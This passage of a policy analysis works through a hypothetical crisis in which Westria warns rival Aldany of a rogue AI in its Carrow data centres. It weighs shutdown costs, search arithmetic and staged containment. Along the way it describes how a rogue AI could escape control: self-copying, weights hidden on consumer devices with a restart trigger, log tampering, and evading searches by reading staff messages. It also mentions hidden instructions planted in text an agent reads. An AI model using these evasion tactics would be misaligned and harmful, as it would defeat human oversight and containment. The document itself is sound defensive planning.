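A better design would compare groups whose crises differ in only one respect. In early 2023, the think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, described in its *Algorithmic Stability*. Players with at least ten years of national security experience received different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. Researchers could adapt this by giving every group Westria's warning and only half of them a neutral party's endorsement of it.

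The researchers would need about 40 groups in each half of the trial to reliably detect an increase from 20% to 50% in the share of groups that agreed to act. RAND has reported four runs of its scenario. Even a large trial would measure the effect only on the kind of people who took part, so it would be most useful if officials from several countries, including rivals, played in their own national teams.

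### What a shutdown would involve

Gruetzemacher sorts ways of containing an AI into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The table applies these classes to Aldany. The military costs are illustrative.

| Measure | Class | Military cost to Aldany |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating particular machines | 0 | Small if other machines can take over their work |
| Halting one data centre | 0 | Loss of everything it runs, such as train scheduling |
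| Cutting network segments | 1 | Slower orders, reports and supply requests |
| Halting groups of data centres | 1 | Disrupted planning and intelligence across the country |
| Cutting power or industrial production | 2 | Stopped factories, and bases running on generators |

The harm a shutdown does depends on what the computers are used for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes an institute workshop that considered the use of AI in nuclear command for strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Losing train schedules for two days would delay an army, but a government without its warning system might be unable to see an attack coming.

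A shutdown would also harm civilians. BCG's *What Happens When Europe's Data Stops Flowing* models a network outage affecting 30% of Europe's population. Even a short outage would delay up to €200 million in digital payments, although cash machines and card readers would keep working offline.

Westria asks Aldany to switch off two buildings, a request that falls between Gruetzemacher's classes. Class 0 goes no further than disrupting a single data centre. Gruetzemacher expects that an AI too widespread for this would probably be running in many places, so a crisis would rarely require halting exactly two or three data centres. Since Westria says that the AI is copying itself to other machines, the panel should ask why Westria thinks switching off only two buildings would be enough.

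The 48-hour limit is also questionable. Gruetzemacher distinguishes circuit breakers, which stop a runaway process and can be reset quickly, from measures against an AI that resists control. The second kind should stay in place until engineers confirm that the threat is gone. In one speculative example, an AI hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that reads the news and restarts the AI when the emergency measures end. Even an ordinary agent might resume when the power returned if nobody had removed its files. Two days without power would therefore achieve little unless Aldany's engineers examined the disks before reconnecting the machines.

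Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to disconnect systems automatically if the breakers themselves are compromised. That is sensible in peacetime, but in a war it would let an enemy stop the trains by damaging a breaker. The framework also deliberately leaves out verification and geopolitics, which are Aldany's main difficulties.

The best argument for an early shutdown is the need for speed. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, and that firewalls and malware scanners may be insufficient. They recommend rapid, flexible containment measures. Flexibility could let Aldany disconnect a few machines in minutes and reconnect them just as quickly if the warning proved false.

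### Persuading Aldany to look

Because only Aldany can examine its networks, and the panel cannot, the panel has to convince Aldany only that the warning is worth checking, not that it is true.

Even a small chance of a rogue AI justifies a search. In the earlier example, a shutdown costs $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of damage. Suppose a private search costs $20 million, finds a rogue AI 80% of the time when there is one, and wrongly reports one 2% of the time when there is not. If Aldany shuts down only when the search finds something, the search is worth its cost whenever the chance of a rogue AI is above about 1%. Aldany put the chance at 5% before the panel had looked at any evidence.

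The search would also be much more informative than a weak endorsement. Among the 1,000 warnings used earlier, it would give a positive result in 40 of the 50 true cases and 19 of the 950 false ones, so a positive result would raise the probability of a rogue AI from 5% to 68%. An endorsement from the panel with the 40% error rate raised it to only about 10%. If the panel's and the search's errors were unrelated, a positive search after that endorsement would raise the probability to 81%, and a negative one would lower it to 2%.

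The 2% error rate applies only if the search team can find out which agents Aldany has authorised. Without that information, the team might mistake the army's own agents for a rogue AI.

By this arithmetic, Aldany should search even without an endorsement. But Aldany may have few people who can do this work, and Westria could send a new warning every day to keep them busy. An endorsement would give the general staff a reason to put this warning first. It would also help the officer who orders the search defend the decision to colleagues who think the enemy is tricking them.

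Searching before ordering a shutdown also weakens one of Westria's best deceptions. If Westria itself had planted the agents in Carrow, a search might expose them, and Aldany would want to remove them no matter who had put them there.

### A request in three stages

Westria would therefore do better to begin with a small request and ask for more only as the evidence improves.

| Stage | Evidence that should suffice | What Westria could gain by lying |
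|---|---|---|
| 1. Check a list of signs privately | A specific list that the panel finds plausible | Wasted staff time, and clues from Aldany's reaction |
| 2. Isolate named systems | A suspicious finding, or an endorsement if the search is inconclusive | Short disruption of systems it chose |
| 3. Shut down more widely, preferably on both sides | Unauthorised agents that Aldany has found itself, and signs that isolation is not enough | A chance to attack while Aldany is weakened |

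**Private checking.** Westria would give the panel the addresses, times, stolen credentials and file hashes from the break-ins, and the panel would pass them to Aldany. This approach is supported by the European exercises, where Shamir and colleagues found that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad warning. The Institute for Security and Technology lists further signs that an AI is acquiring resources without permission, including unexpected network connections, unusual requests for access, and odd calls to other programs. Aldany's engineers could look for these without Westria's help.

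Aldany would not have to report what it found, or even admit that it had looked, but Westria might still learn something. If a stolen password on the list stopped working an hour later, Westria would know that Aldany had taken the list seriously and could cancel passwords quickly. Westria could also list traces of a genuine Aldanian defence program, hoping that Aldany would disable the program. Aldany should therefore avoid visible changes during the check and ask who owns a program before removing it.

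**Isolation.** If the check finds something suspicious, Aldany could disconnect the affected machines but leave them running, because cutting the power would destroy evidence in their memory. Before disconnecting them, it would move the train schedules to clean computers or paper. Quick isolation is already ordinary practice against some cyberattacks. The Belgian cybersecurity authority's guide to wipers, malware that destroys data, advises organisations to isolate their backups immediately (CCB 2026). Aldany could likewise isolate its copies of the train schedules before deciding anything else.

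If isolation would cost $200 million and prevent $2.5 billion of damage, it would be worthwhile if the chance of a rogue AI was above 8%. Even the weak endorsement would therefore be enough when a search was inconclusive. Aldany should choose the hour of isolation itself and keep it secret, so that Westria could not plan an attack around it.

Isolation can also test the warning. Suppose the agents are constantly attacking decoys that the panel runs in neutral countries. Aldany secretly picks one of the 144 ten-minute periods in a day and disconnects the Carrow buildings during it. The panel then sends Aldany its record of the day's attacks. If the attacks would otherwise have been equally likely to stop in any period, the chance that they stopped in the chosen one by coincidence is 1 in 144.

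A match would be strong evidence that the attacks passed through Carrow, but not that the agents were rogue, because disconnecting agents that were following orders would have the same effect. If the attacks soon resumed from another address, Carrow might have been only a relay, or the AI might have copies elsewhere. Stix and colleagues grade loss of control partly by its persistence, and this test would give Aldany some early evidence of persistence.

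Aldany should consider **a wider shutdown** only if it has found unauthorised agents and isolation has failed or come too late. The institute's warning levels suggest a similar dividing line. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), one of the framework's authors explains that the move from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

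A positive search combined with even a weak endorsement would put the chance that the AI was rogue at 81%, above the 50% threshold in the earlier example where Westria might attack during the shutdown. If an attack would do more harm than in that example, Aldany should keep its own forces on alert and insist that Westria shut down comparable systems at the same time.

The drawback of working in stages is delay. If the AI's copies doubled every six hours, there would be four times as many after a 12-hour search. Aldany could reduce this risk by setting a deadline for the search and preparing to isolate the buildings during the search.

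### Ways the private check could fail

If Westria offers a program that scans for the AI, Aldany should refuse to run it, because the program could steal data or open a way into the network. Aldany should accept only a plain-text list of what to look for and search with its own software. A person should read the list before an AI agent analyses it, because the text might contain hidden instructions. The panel could write a simple scanner and publish its code, but Aldany would still have to inspect the code and build the program itself.

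The search could also alert the AI. Agents that can read staff messages might learn about the search before it starts, then hide, copy themselves elsewhere or damage the machines. Players in one of the RAND runs raised a similar problem and wanted communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised. Aldany's team could meet in person, keep its notes on paper and copy network traffic with separate equipment instead of logging in to the suspect machines. This would reveal less about what was happening inside the machines, so the team might eventually have to examine them directly. Someone should then be standing by to disconnect them.

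Aldany's own logs might be wrong, as some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts were. The team should compare them with offline backups, the separate traffic recordings and the logs the panel obtained from other countries. If the AI's tampering cut the search's detection rate from 80% to 40%, the chance of a rogue AI after a weak endorsement and a negative search result would be 6% instead of 2%. That is below the threshold for isolation, but high enough to justify another search by a different method.

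People can hide evidence too. The officers who deployed the agents might report that everything was under control, for much the same reason that ministers in the European exercises were reluctant to act against a company they had funded. Aldany should give the search to a team outside those officers' chain of command, with authority to ask every service, including intelligence, which agents it runs.
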